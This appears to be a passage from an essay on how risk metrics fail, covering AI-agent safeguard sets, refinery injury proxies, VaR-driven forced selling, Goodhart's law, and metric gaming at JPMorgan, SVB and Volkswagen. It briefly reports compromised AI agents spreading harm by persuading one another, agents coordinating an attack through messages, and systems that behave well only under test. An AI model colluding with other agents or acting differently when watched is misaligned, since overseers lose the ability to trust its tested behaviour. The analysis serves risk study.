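The product of probability, severity and reach is like the RPN but uses real quantities instead of ranks. Multiplying the factors' averages still understates the expected loss if the factors rise together. In the simulation, an attack makes harmful actions more likely, weakens detection and repair, and widens the agent's reach. The product of the averages is $838 per customer session, but the true average loss is $1,775.

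### The set of acceptable safeguards

In place of a number, Nagaraj and Lee report every combination of safeguards that would make the remaining harm acceptable:

ρ(X) = {m : X(m) ∈ A}

X stands for the possible harms, m for a combination of safeguards, X(m) for the harms that remain with those safeguards in place, and A for the results the institution has decided to accept. In the example, A has separate limits for financial loss, data exposure and compliance breaches, and it caps the chance of an irreversible catastrophe, such as a large payment that nobody can recall, at one in 1,000 per session.

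A simulation of 500,000 sessions varied human review and reversibility from 0 to 3. About 53 percent of the combinations were acceptable. Below a review level of about 1, no amount of reversibility was enough, because it could not recall the payments. A combined "protection" score would hide that boundary, since high reversibility could offset low review in the score. Against an attacker 1.5 times as strong, only 38 percent of the combinations were acceptable.

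This version limited the 99 percent VaR of financial loss to $2,500. With the same limit on ES instead, no combination was acceptable. Without safeguards, the VaR was about $17,000 and the ES about $166,000. The ES was much higher because irrecoverable payments were rare but typically around $80,000 each.

They then added a safeguard that removes the agent's ability to make such payments. Their proof that nothing else can replace it uses the definition of ES. If each catastrophe costs at least θ and has a probability p no greater than 1 − α, then

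ES_α ≥ θ × p / (1 − α)

With a minimum cost of $50,000, a probability of about 0.6 percent and α at 99 percent, the ES is at least about $30,000, twelve times the limit. The formula omits review and reversibility because Nagaraj and Lee assume that neither affects these payments, and the result depends mostly on that assumption. They acknowledge that review can partly replace prevention if reviewers can stop some of the payments. In their first simulation, reviewers blocked 90 percent of the harmful actions they examined.

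The limit on catastrophes is also looser than it looks. With a million sessions a year, a one-in-1,000 chance per session permits about 1,000 irreversible catastrophes a year. Nagaraj and Lee point this out and conclude that the institution should make such actions impossible instead of choosing a tolerable probability.

### Many agents on one model

Their result on shared models extends the earlier example of the insurer whose 10,000 customers all used the same flawed part. Suppose many agents run on one foundation model, a large AI model on which developers build other systems. With probability p, a fault in the model costs every agent M at the same time. Each agent also has independent losses that average μ. As the number of agents grows, the ES of the average loss per agent approaches

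M × p / (1 − α) + μ

provided that p is no greater than 1 − α. The number of agents does not appear, so adding more cannot reduce this amount. If M is 1, p is 3 percent, μ is 0.15 and α is 95 percent, the ES approaches 0.75, although the expected loss is only 0.18. Without the shared fault, it would approach 0.15.

In a separate simulation in dollars, a single agent needed the equivalent of $2,245 in capital. With 256 agents, the requirement fell to $153 per agent if they were independent, but only to $782 if they all used the same model. Pooling agents on the same model still cut the requirement per agent by about two thirds, so Nagaraj and Lee's statement that a fleet on one model earns no credit for diversification is too strong for this example.

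Agents can also compromise each other. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, an outbreak stays small. At an average of two, it can reach about 80 percent of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into isolated halves would confine an outbreak that starts in only one half to about 40 percent of the fleet. Isolation has to cover conversation as well as software. A technical attack that spreads to 0.8 others on average dies out, but if compromised agents also persuade 0.4 others on average to take the same harmful action, and persuaded agents spread the harm by both routes, the total is 1.2 and the outbreak can reach 31 percent of the fleet. Persuasion between agents deserves attention because the agents in OpenAI's July test coordinated their attack through messages.

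Running different models would reduce the shared fault, and Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any one model in advance. But they also show that agents on entirely different models can fail together if they defer to each other more under stress. We don't yet know whether real agents do this, but experiments could test it.

### Choosing from the set

An institution with a set of acceptable options still has to pick one, and its choice seems to bring back the single number. Nagaraj and Lee's own method ends by assigning a cost to each safeguard and selecting the cheapest acceptable combination, which costs 8.88 in their units. They also calculate that allowing one more unit of data exposure would save 0.48, and allowing one more unit of compliance breaches would save 0.30. An institution that knows this and keeps its limits acts as if one unit of data exposure were as bad as 1.6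 units of compliance breaches. The limits therefore imply the exchange rate that Nagaraj and Lee called indefensible.

They reply that the set contains information that a single score would lose, such as the minimum level of review needed for any other measure to help. They also argue that a score turns an absolute ban into a very large penalty, which a large enough benefit can outweigh.

Expected utility theory gives the strongest reason to want a single ranking of options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, she acts as if she gave every outcome a utility and chose the gamble with the highest average. She must be able to compare any two gambles, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. Adding the same chance of some third outcome to both gambles must not change her preference.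 However bad an outcome is, she must also be willing to accept a small enough chance of it for a large enough gain. An absolute ban on risking a particular harm breaks this last condition, but so would refusing to cross a road to collect a fortune because of the small chance of being killed.

Refusing to compare harms can also be wasteful. If one agency spends $1 million for each death it prevents and another spends $100 million, moving $100 million from the second to the first would prevent 100 deaths instead of one. Finding such waste requires comparing deaths with money.

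However, expected utility ranks whole plans rather than individual hazards. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, points out that these rankings can conflict when the benefits of different measures are correlated. Suppose a company can afford two of three repairs. Two of them would each prevent losses of 10, but they fix the same leak, so making both still prevents only 10. The third would prevent losses of 6. If the company works down a priority list, it chooses the first two repairs and prevents losses of 10, but combining either of them with the third would prevent 16. Accepting expected utility is therefore no reason to calculate an RPN for each fault.

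The requirement that a decision-maker can compare any two options is hard to meet when the harms differ in kind. A board might be unable to choose between plan A, with fewer data leaks, and plan B, with fewer payment errors. If it thought the plans were equally good, making plan A $100 cheaper would lead it to choose plan A. That price cut probably wouldn't decide the choice, which suggests that the board has no preference between the plans but doesn't regard them as equally good.

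Economists describe such incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions, and count one plan as better only if it has higher utility under every function in the set. If it is defensible to count each infection as equal to anywhere from 1 to 4 falls, North and South can't be ranked. But a hospital with 9 infections and 14 falls is safer than both at every weight, so many comparisons don't require agreement on the weights.

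Board members may also each have clear weights but disagree with one another. Suppose the finance department ranks three plans in the order A, B, C, the security department ranks them B, C, A, and the compliance department ranks them C, A, B. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The board can still choose a plan, perhaps by letting the chair decide, but that choice would not reflect a ranking the board holds as a group.

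Someone has to choose, but the choice doesn't prove that agreed weights existed beforehand or that a risk report should present them as measurements. A report could list each acceptable plan with its cost and remaining harms, and leave the trade-off to the board. This works badly when no plan is acceptable, as in the simulation with the ES limit. A company in that position can decline to deploy an AI agent, but a hospital has to stay open, so its managers must exceed one of their limits and have to compare the harms to decide which one.

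## Proxies: when the easily counted hazard is not the dangerous one

A proxy replaces the harm of interest with something easier to count. It therefore omits that harm, whereas a composite score includes it but may weight it badly. Refineries, for instance, have long treated their injury rate as a sign of how well they control the risk of an explosion.

A proxy works if it moves with its target across the cases that matter. A correlation in past data doesn't guarantee this for any proxy, including an AI safety test. Suppose good managers prevent both injuries and explosions, so that plants with few injuries also have few explosions. An inspector could then use injury rates to find badly managed plants. But if one manager cuts injuries by handing out better boots, her injury rate falls while the chance of an explosion stays the same, so she can't use the rate to tell whether a change at her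 own plant has made an explosion less likely.

### Slips and explosions

Engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls, vehicle accidents and similar events that usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases by keeping dangerous materials inside pipes and tanks.

A company can prevent many falls with training, handrails and stricter rules. To prevent explosions, it has to replace thinning pipes, test alarms and sometimes shut down a profitable unit for repairs. If it spends more on preventing falls and less on maintenance, injuries can drop within months, while the neglected pipes may take years to fail.

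The usual American measure of personal safety is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR):

TRIR = recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 / hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a rate of 1 means roughly one case per hundred workers. A case is recordable if, for example, it requires more than first aid or keeps someone off work.

A hypothetical refinery has 2,000 workers and 40 recordable injuries a year, or 2 per 100 workers. A safety campaign halves the injuries to 20. Over the same period, poor maintenance raises the yearly chance of an explosion that would injure 180 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The explosion's contribution to expected injuries rises from 0.18 to 1.8 a year, but the expected total still falls from about 40 to 22. Even managers who knew the exact expected injury rate would see it fall by almost half while the chance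 of an explosion rose tenfold.

Managers justified their trust in the proxy with Heinrich's safety pyramid, a 1931 theory that minor and serious injuries occur in fixed ratios and have the same causes. If that were true, preventing sprains would also prevent deaths.

### Texas City

At 1:04 p.m. on 23 March 2005, the control system at BP's Texas City refinery showed 7.9 feet of liquid in a distillation tower that held 158 feet. Operators were restarting the tower after maintenance and had pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without draining any. The high-level alarm did not sound. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour ignited, probably at an idling pickup truck, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers. Some contractors had just returned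 from a lunch celebrating an excellent injury record, according to Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012).

The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes what BP's managers had been measuring before an explosion at one of the company's refineries. In July 2004, the refinery told BP's head of refining and marketing that its recordable injury rate was the "best ever". By then, a ruptured furnace pipe had caused a fire that did $30 million in damage, and a contractor had fallen to his death. Hot water and steam killed two more workers that September. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

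BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

Other measures at the refinery worsened. Between 2002 and 2004, releases of material from equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. The refinery's completion rate for process-safety repairs and other agreed actions fell from 95 to 79 percent. Its equipment was available less of the time than that of any of the other 28 refineries in a Gulf Coast comparison.

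The stack of the unit that exploded had released flammable material eight times before, but BP investigated only two of these releases as safety incidents, and three appeared in none of its databases. The liquid in the unit's tower had risen above the range of the level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups over the previous five years. Managers knew before the last startup that the gauge, a sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, but the refinery started the unit anyway.

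Investigators who look for warnings after an explosion usually find some, and a rise in recorded leaks can mean that people are recording them more carefully. But at Texas City, the leaks, unfinished repairs and equipment breakdowns all suggested that the refinery was dangerous. Some employees also warned, in a safety plan dated eight days before the explosion, that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

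In 2004, three BP engineers, including the process-safety manager at Texas City, published a paper on earlier accidents at the company's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland. They warned that measures such as days away from work were a poor guide to process safety. The Chemical Safety Board found that many BP managers, including executives, knew little about the lessons of Grangemouth.

The injury rate was only part of the problem. Cost measures determined 50 percent of the refinery's bonuses and safety 10 percent, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. A better safety measure would still have had only a fifth of the weight given to cost. Budget cuts had damaged maintenance for more than a decade, but the injury rate helped executives believe that the refinery was getting safer.

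The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former Secretary of State James Baker, examined BP's five American refineries. It credited BP with improving personal safety but concluded, as Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal, that the company had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel also warned that a long time without a process accident does not show that all is well.

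Like BP, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, relied on injury rates as a proxy. It focused its inspections nationally on sites where those rates were high. The Chemical Safety Board found that this drew attention away from rare catastrophes. A refinery that reduced worker falls could therefore become less likely to have its pipes inspected.

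### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean, killing eleven workers. According to ISHN's *Chemical Safety Board findings vs. OSHA's emphasis on the numbers*, company executives had flown to the rig that day partly to congratulate the crew on having no lost-time incidents, meaning injuries that keep someone off work.

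*A Better Process Safety Management System Might Have Revealed Deepwater Horizon Deficiencies*, the lead investigator's account in EHS Today, describes Transocean's two main safety measures, recordable injuries and a "total potential severity rate". After the disaster, the company scored itself zero on recordable injuries, but its score on the severity rate still allowed top managers to collect safety bonuses. A second measure does little good if a blowout that kills eleven people barely affects it.

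Transocean had refused to cooperate with the investigation. When the preliminary findings came out in July 2012, it said it was gratified that investigators had recognised its commitment to personal safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). Investigators pointed out that BP and Transocean had both already had near-misses with lessons for Macondo, including one in December 2009. They had not criticised Transocean's commitment to personal safety, which may well have been real.

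Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon show that a site can have a good injury record and still be at high risk of disaster. We cannot infer from these cases how common this is, because investigators studied the sites only after they had exploded, and many sites with equally good records have never had an explosion.

### How precise is an injury rate?

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) used a larger dataset in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*. It contained monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked at ten construction companies over 15 years. They fitted statistical models to each company's past injury rates and tested how well the models predicted later rates. They concluded that 96 to 98 percent of the changes in the rate were random, and that a company needed at least 100 months of data before its past rate was a reasonable guide to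 its future one.

Injuries have causes, but the number at a site each year also varies by chance. A site with a true rate of 1 recordable injury per 200,000 hours, and 200,000 hours of work a year, has a 37 percent chance of no recordable injuries that year, a 37 percent chance of one, and a 26 percent chance of two or more. Its manager could win a prize one year and be reprimanded the next even though nothing on the site had changed.

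The researchers calculated that a company reporting a rate of 1.0, or one injury per 200,000 hours, needs about 300 million hours of work to justify the decimal place. If injuries occur at random, the 95 percent margin of error on a count of N injuries is about 1.96/√N of the total. A margin of 5 percent, which would put the true rate between 0.95 and 1.05, requires about 1,540 injuries. At a rate of 1.0, that takes about 307 million hours, or a year's work by more than 150,000 people.

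Many useful comparisons need far less data. An analyst needs roughly 5 million hours of work from each of two companies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that one's true rate is 2 and the other's is 1. That is a year's work for about 2,400 people at each company. Distinguishing 1.0 from 0.8 takes about 70 million hours from each. A client who chooses between two small contractors because of such a gap is mostly rewarding luck, but a large company could notice if its injury rate doubled.

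Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between the injury rate and deaths, which contradicts Heinrich's pyramid. This result is less certain than the arithmetic about precision. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a modest association would be hard to detect, and the paper gives neither the number of deaths nor a margin of error. Construction deaths also differ from refinery explosions, so the result may not apply to refineries.

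One of the paper's headline figures, 3.26 trillion hours of data, must be wrong. The same figure appears in the peer-reviewed version by Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021). Ten companies would need about 109 million full-time workers to accumulate that many hours in 15 years. If the true figure is 3.26 billion, they would need about 109,000, which is plausible. The calculation of 300 million hours does not depend on the size of the data set, but the error is a reason to check the rest of the paper independently.

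According to ENR's *Civil Engineering Professor Challenges Conventional Wisdom on Measuring Jobsite Safety*, the study excited safety professionals who already suspected that the industry was obsessed with the injury rate. But abandoning the rate would be a mistake, because falls and vehicle accidents disable and kill people, and a company can't tell whether it is preventing them without counting them. The Chemical Safety Board itself considers personal-safety measures important for frequent accidents with limited consequences. Over enough hours worked, the injury rate is a sound measure of the injuries it counts, if workers report them.

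### Leading and lagging indicators

After Texas City, investigators urged companies to measure process safety directly, with lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened, such as leaks. A leading indicator tracks whether people are doing the work that prevents failures, such as inspecting equipment on time.

Leading indicators are not necessarily about the right hazard. The examples below come from slides by the Chemical Safety Board. (A kick is an unplanned flow of oil, gas or water into a well during drilling.)

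| | Personal safety | Process safety |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | Recordable injury rate, days away from work | Leaks of oil or gas, number of kicks |
| Leading | Refresher training on time, observations of workers' behaviour | Inspection frequency, completion of agreed actions, response to kicks |

Texas City used employees' observations of how people worked as a leading indicator, and in 2004 employees submitted 48,000 of them. The programme rarely covered equipment or managers' decisions, so it could have grown tenfold without anyone noticing the faulty level gauge.

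In April 2010, the month of the Macondo blowout, the American Petroleum Institute published a four-tier set of process-safety indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants. Tiers 1 and 2 count larger and smaller releases. Tier 3 counts demands on safety systems, such as when a tower fills past its safe limit, and Tier 4 tracks routine work such as inspections. Under a scheme like this, the high liquid levels in earlier startups at Texas City could have counted as warnings even though nobody was hurt.

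These indicators are more closely linked to explosions than falls are, because a major refinery explosion usually requires a release of flammable material. But they are still proxies, and a count of leaks gives a dripping flange the same weight as a ruptured pipe unless someone grades the leaks by size. A low count of near-misses can mean that the plant is safe or that workers are afraid to report them, and the refinery's plan for 2005 listed fear of reporting as a risk.

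Leading indicators can also measure paperwork. Maintenance staff at Texas City could close a job on the computer without having done the work, so a completion rate of 100 percent would not have guaranteed a working alarm. The refinery's process-safety manager noted that completion of agreed actions had declined since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. Restoring the bonus might have raised the figure partly through false entries, as Goodhart's law would suggest. After Macondo, the Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Blowout and Explosion* recommended that independent parties verify critical safety equipment and that companies track any failures found this way as an indicator.

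There is little direct evidence that such indicators predict disasters. Safety+Health's *Missing the 'bigger picture'* reports that investigators thought a strong system of them might have revealed deficiencies before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, but they were judging one accident in hindsight.

Testing directly whether the indicators predict disasters would take a very long time. Suppose a country has 130 refineries and each has a disaster once in 1,000 years on average, so the country has one about every eight years. If the half with worse indicators had twice as many disasters as the other half, researchers would need about 70 disasters to have a good chance of confirming the difference, which would take more than five centuries. They can get an answer sooner by testing whether the indicators predict serious leaks, but then they must assume that serious leaks are a good proxy for disasters.

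Measuring safeguards directly at least provides more data, because a site may go years without a death, while an observer can check hundreds of safeguards in a month. Hallowell and colleagues recommended frequent checks of the safety system itself. Their research group's later proposals, listed in CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR*, include "high-energy control assessments". In these, an observer looks for hazards with enough energy to kill, such as a suspended load, and records whether an effective safeguard is in place.

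## When people respond to the metric: forced selling, gaming and test awareness

A bonus for completed repairs at Texas City could have led staff to record work they had not done, making the refinery look safer than it was. Endogenous risk is risk that people and institutions inside a system create through their responses, including their responses to a metric.

People's responses to a risk metric can undermine it in two different ways. In forced selling, everyone reports honestly and obeys the limits, but because they all sell at once to do so, they cause the losses that the limits were meant to prevent. In gaming, people change the reported number while leaving the risk unchanged or raising it. Auditors and penalties can reduce gaming, but not forced selling.

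### A bridge and a trading floor

*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) explains forced selling by comparing it to the swaying of a footbridge. London's Millennium Bridge began to sway violently within moments of opening on 10 June 2000, although its engineers had designed it to carry far more than the weight of the crowd. Each walker pushes sideways with about 25 newtons of force, alternately left and right. If a thousand people walk independently, these pushes largely cancel out. But when the deck moves, people all adjust their stance at the same moment to keep their balance, which moves the deck further. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then rose sharply when ten more joined.

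Belykh and colleagues argued in *Nature Communications* in 2021 that the swaying could start without the walkers falling into step. Their explanation still depends on people adjusting to keep their balance, so the lesson for risk is the same.

Danielsson and Shin say that markets behave like the bridge when traders react to prices and their reactions move prices in turn. They compare ordinary risk models to roulette, where bets don't affect the wheel, and a market in distress to poker.

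Suppose a group of banks holds the same shares, worth $100 billion in total. The daily volatility of the shares, which is the standard deviation of their returns, is 1 percent. Under a bell curve the banks' 99 percent daily VaR is 2.33 percent of the holding, or $2.33 billion, and their VaR limits add up to exactly this amount. Every evening they update the volatility σ from the day's return r, using the weights that J.P. Morgan published in the 1990s:

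new σ² = 0.94 × old σ² + 0.06 × r²

Suppose also that every $5 billion of shares the banks sell lowers the price by 1 percent the next day.

| Day | Fall in price | New volatility | VaR before sales | Sales needed to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.22% | $2.75 billion | $14.8 billion |
| 2 | 3.0% | 1.38% | $2.57 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.39% | $2.31 billion | None |

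Bad news causes the fall on the first day. The banks' holding is now worth $97 billion, but its VaR has risen because the volatility estimate has risen by more than the holding has shrunk. The banks sell, and their sales cause the falls on the second and third days, when there is no news. The price drops by 7.3 percent in total.

If only one small bank had a VaR limit, its sales would hardly affect the price and the fall would stay at 3 percent. If the market were half as deep, so that $2.5 billion of sales lowered the price by 1 percent, the fall would reach about 22 percent. Yet the VaR on the evening before the bad news is $2.33 billion in all three cases, because it depends on past returns and the size of the holding, and doesn't account for how many other banks have the same limit or how much the market can absorb.

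*Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001) simulated a whole market of this kind. When many traders had VaR limits, prices were lower and more volatile, and slumps were deeper and lasted longer. *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand) found the same sequence of falling prices, rising measured risk and further sales in the crisis of 2007 to 2009.

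### Selling into a fall

The clearest historical case dates from the 1980s, before banks used VaR widely, when many American fund managers used portfolio insurance. This was a rule for selling shares as prices fell and buying them back as prices rose, which imitates a contract that pays out in a crash. Formal programmes covered about $100 billion, or around 3 percent of the market. Between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October 1987, share prices fell by about 10 percent. By Danielsson and Shin's account, which draws on the official inquiry, the rules called for roughly $12 billion of sales in those days, but the managers had sold only about $4 billion. They still had the rest to sell on Monday, when the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 percent.

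The dollar's fall against the yen in October 1998 also looks like forced selling. Investors had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets, and nearly everyone expected the dollar to keep rising. It fell from 131 yen to 112 between 7 October and lunchtime the next day in London. Over that week it lost about 15 percent against the yen but less than 2 percent against the German mark. Bad news about the American economy would probably have weakened the dollar against both currencies, but investors repaying yen loans needed to buy only yen.

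Danielsson and Shin conclude from such cases that a moderate fall is unlikely in a market where many people have borrowed to make the same bet. Either the price holds or it falls a long way, because a fall large enough to force some sales will force others. The loss distribution then has two peaks, and a bell curve fitted to quiet days covers only one of them.

These episodes are better evidence for the general mechanism than for blaming VaR. In 1987 the selling came from portfolio insurance. Long-Term Capital Management's profits had attracted many imitators by the time it collapsed, and the selling then came largely from lenders' demands for more collateral. Fear might also make a trader with no limit sell when prices fall. VaR limits add a rule that makes banks sell at the same time, and the more similar their models are, the more closely their sales coincide.

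Some regulators have relaxed their tests to avoid forced selling. British life insurers normally had to show that they could survive a further 25 percent fall in share prices. Regulators suspended this test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and relaxed it in the summer of 2002, so that insurers would not all have to sell shares to pass. But this weakened the test just when insurers were most likely to be in trouble.

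### A limit that makes the worst case worse

A VaR limit can increase losses even if only one trader has it and her sales never move the price. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro modeled an investor who wants the best results for her tolerance of risk but must keep the probability of ending below some floor at or under a stated level. They found that she protects herself against moderately bad outcomes but not the worst ones, in which she loses more than she would have without the limit.

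An example with invented prices shows why. An investor has $100 to spend on claims that each pay $1 in one of three states of the economy. Claims on the worst state cost the most relative to its probability, because that is when everyone most wants money. She maximises the average logarithm of her final wealth, a standard way to represent moderate caution. The limit requires a 95 percent probability that she ends up with at least $90.

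| State | Probability | Price of a $1 claim | Wealth with no limit | Wealth with the VaR limit | Wealth with a $90 floor in every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | $0.75 | $120 | $115 | $103 |
| Bad | 5% | $0.10 | $50 | $90 | $90 |
| Worst | 5% | $0.15 | $33 | $32 | $90 |

With no limit, she ends below $90 in both the bad and the worst state, which have a combined probability of 10 percent. To comply, she needs $90 in one of the two. Raising her wealth to $90 would cost an extra $4 in the bad state and an extra $8.50 in the worst, so she protects herself in the bad state. She pays for this by holding fewer claims on the other two states, and her wealth in the worst state falls from about $33 to $32.

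The extra loss in this example is small, and the trader is not trying to deceive anyone. She complies in the cheapest way, which under this limit means ignoring the tail. Guldimann's managers, who sought profits with a low VaR, had a stronger motive and presumably went further.

Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses instead of their probability. Under that rule, losses in the worst states are smaller than with no limit, and for plausible parameters the expected losses under a VaR limit can be several times larger than under theirs. In their model, a market containing VaR-limited investors became more volatile when prices were falling and less volatile when they were rising, which agrees with the example of the banks.

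The result depends on the assumptions that the investor can insure against any state at a known price and must satisfy the limit only at the end of the period, whereas banks calculate VaR daily. Cuoco, He and Isaenko showed in 2008 that an investor who must continually recalculate her VaR and stay within the limit takes less risk than she would without the limit. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) let prices jump suddenly as well as move smoothly, and found that the limited investor then behaves more like one who insures every state, which eases the problem. VaR limits can therefore increase extreme losses when checks are rare and traders have a cheap way to move losses into the part of the distribution that the limit ignores, but it would be wrong to say that they generally do.

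### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People now usually use Goodhart's law more broadly to mean that a measure tends to become unreliable once it becomes a target. The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more a society relies on an indicator to make decisions, the more people will try to distort it.

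"Tends to lose its value" covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them.

Regressional failures need no bad behaviour at all. Suppose the measure M is the goal G plus random error, and a manager picks whatever scores highest on M. She selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky errors. If the two are independent, follow bell curves and have averages of zero, then

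E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

If the error in a safety measure varies as much as contractors' actual safety does, a contractor who scores 3 points above average can be expected to be only 1.5 points safer than average. A more accurate measure narrows this gap, but some gap remains unless the measure has no error.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into a range where the old relationship no longer applies. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge in winds stronger than it was built for. The gauge reads too low, so measured speed no longer predicts damage in the strongest storms. UBS's mortgage hedges, which relied on a history of small losses, failed in a similar way.

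The causal variant comes from intervening in the system being measured. Someone who uses wind measurements to decide where to build windmills may build so many that they slow the wind, even if the original measurements were accurate. The refinery manager who hands out better boots also breaks the link between injuries and explosions by intervening. Forced selling resembles the windmill example because the banks' sales change the volatility they have just measured.

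Finally, in the adversarial variant, other people have their own goals. The usual example is a story, perhaps untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. Only this variant is gaming, and people who game a metric can exploit any of the other three variants. For example, a trader who looks for risks outside the VaR threshold deliberately produces an extremal failure.

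The damage from optimising a measure depends on how wrong the measure can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. VaR may be roughly right for most of a bank's possible trades and badly wrong for a few, such as a contract that earns $1,000 a day until it loses $1 million. A trader who searches for the highest profit per dollar of VaR will find those few almost exclusively, though someone picking trades at random would rarely find one.

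### Half the VaR overnight

J.P. Morgan had done more than any other bank to popularise VaR. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) describes how its successor, JPMorgan Chase, became the best-documented case of a bank changing its risk metric instead of reducing its risk. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested spare deposits and also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The portfolio was meant to offset losses on the bank's loans. Its net notional value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

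In mid-January the office exceeded its own VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model. Its VaR on 27 January was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one, so the breach ended without any sale. The traders then used the extra room to add to their positions.

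The new model contained errors. It ran on spreadsheets into which someone copied data by hand, and the bank's inquiry found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 2 to 3, the correct figure was 1 / 2.5, or 40 percent, but the spreadsheet gave 1 / 5, or 20 percent. The mistake halved every change, and so halved the calculated volatility. In May the bank went back to the old model and revised its figure for the office's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

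VaR was one of five main risk metrics with limits or warning levels. Two of the others measured how much the portfolio would lose if credit became riskier, one was a stress test, and one tracked losses already made. The portfolio breached all five, and the office recorded more than 330 breaches between 1 January and 30 April. In February, a separate calculation made for regulatory purposes projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year. A manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", but the portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2 billion.

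It is less clear whether the office set out to game its VaR. Staff had started work on the new model before the January breach, they believed that the old one overstated the risk, and the bank's reviewers approved the replacement. The Senate report stresses that the office was also under pressure to reduce its measured risk. People would surely have searched for mistakes if the new model had doubled the reported VaR during the breach, but it halved the figure, which solved their immediate problem. Checking only unwelcome results biases a risk metric downwards, even if everyone involved is honest.

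The faulty VaR figures cannot be blamed for everything that went wrong. The portfolio repeatedly exceeded its limits on four other metrics, and managers raised the limits, challenged the calculations or carried on. They might have treated correct VaR figures the same way.

### Deposits that stayed longer on paper

Silicon Valley Bank reduced its measured risk by changing an assumption. It had invested deposits from technology companies in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's failure on "a textbook case of mismanagement" and on supervisors who did not act forcefully enough.

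How badly a rise in rates hurts a bank depends on its deposits as well as its bonds. Deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, provided that customers leave them there. A hypothetical bank with 200 in bonds and loans, 185 in deposits and 15 of its own capital shows how much that condition matters if rates rise by two percentage points. The usual measure of sensitivity to rates is duration, roughly the percentage change in value for each percentage-point change in rates. The bank's assets have a duration of 4, so they lose 8 percent of their value, or 16.

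| Assumed duration of deposits | Gain on deposits | Net loss | Share of capital lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 12.95 | 3.05 | 20% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 57% |
| 0 (depositors leave at once) | 0 | 16 | 107% |

The bank's bonds and deposits are the same in every row. Nobody can observe how long depositors will stay, so an analyst has to estimate it, and a manager who wants a better result can ask for a longer estimate.

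The Federal Reserve found that Silicon Valley Bank lowered its measured interest-rate risk in April 2022 by assuming that its deposits had a longer duration, without taking any risk off its balance sheet. The measure was above the bank's limit at the time, and rates were already rising. The evidence for the new assumption was weak, because many of the deposits were recent and higher rates usually make depositors leave sooner. The bank also removed some of its protection against rising rates to protect its income if they fell. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

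A deposit assumption is harder to check than JPMorgan's spreadsheet, where an auditor can prove that a formula divides by the wrong number. Until depositors leave, someone who doubts the assumption can only offer a different judgement.

### Systems that recognise a test

At both banks people altered the calculation, but engineers can also build a product that behaves well only while someone is measuring it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full emission controls only during the test, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test results were accurate, but only for the cars' behaviour in the laboratory.

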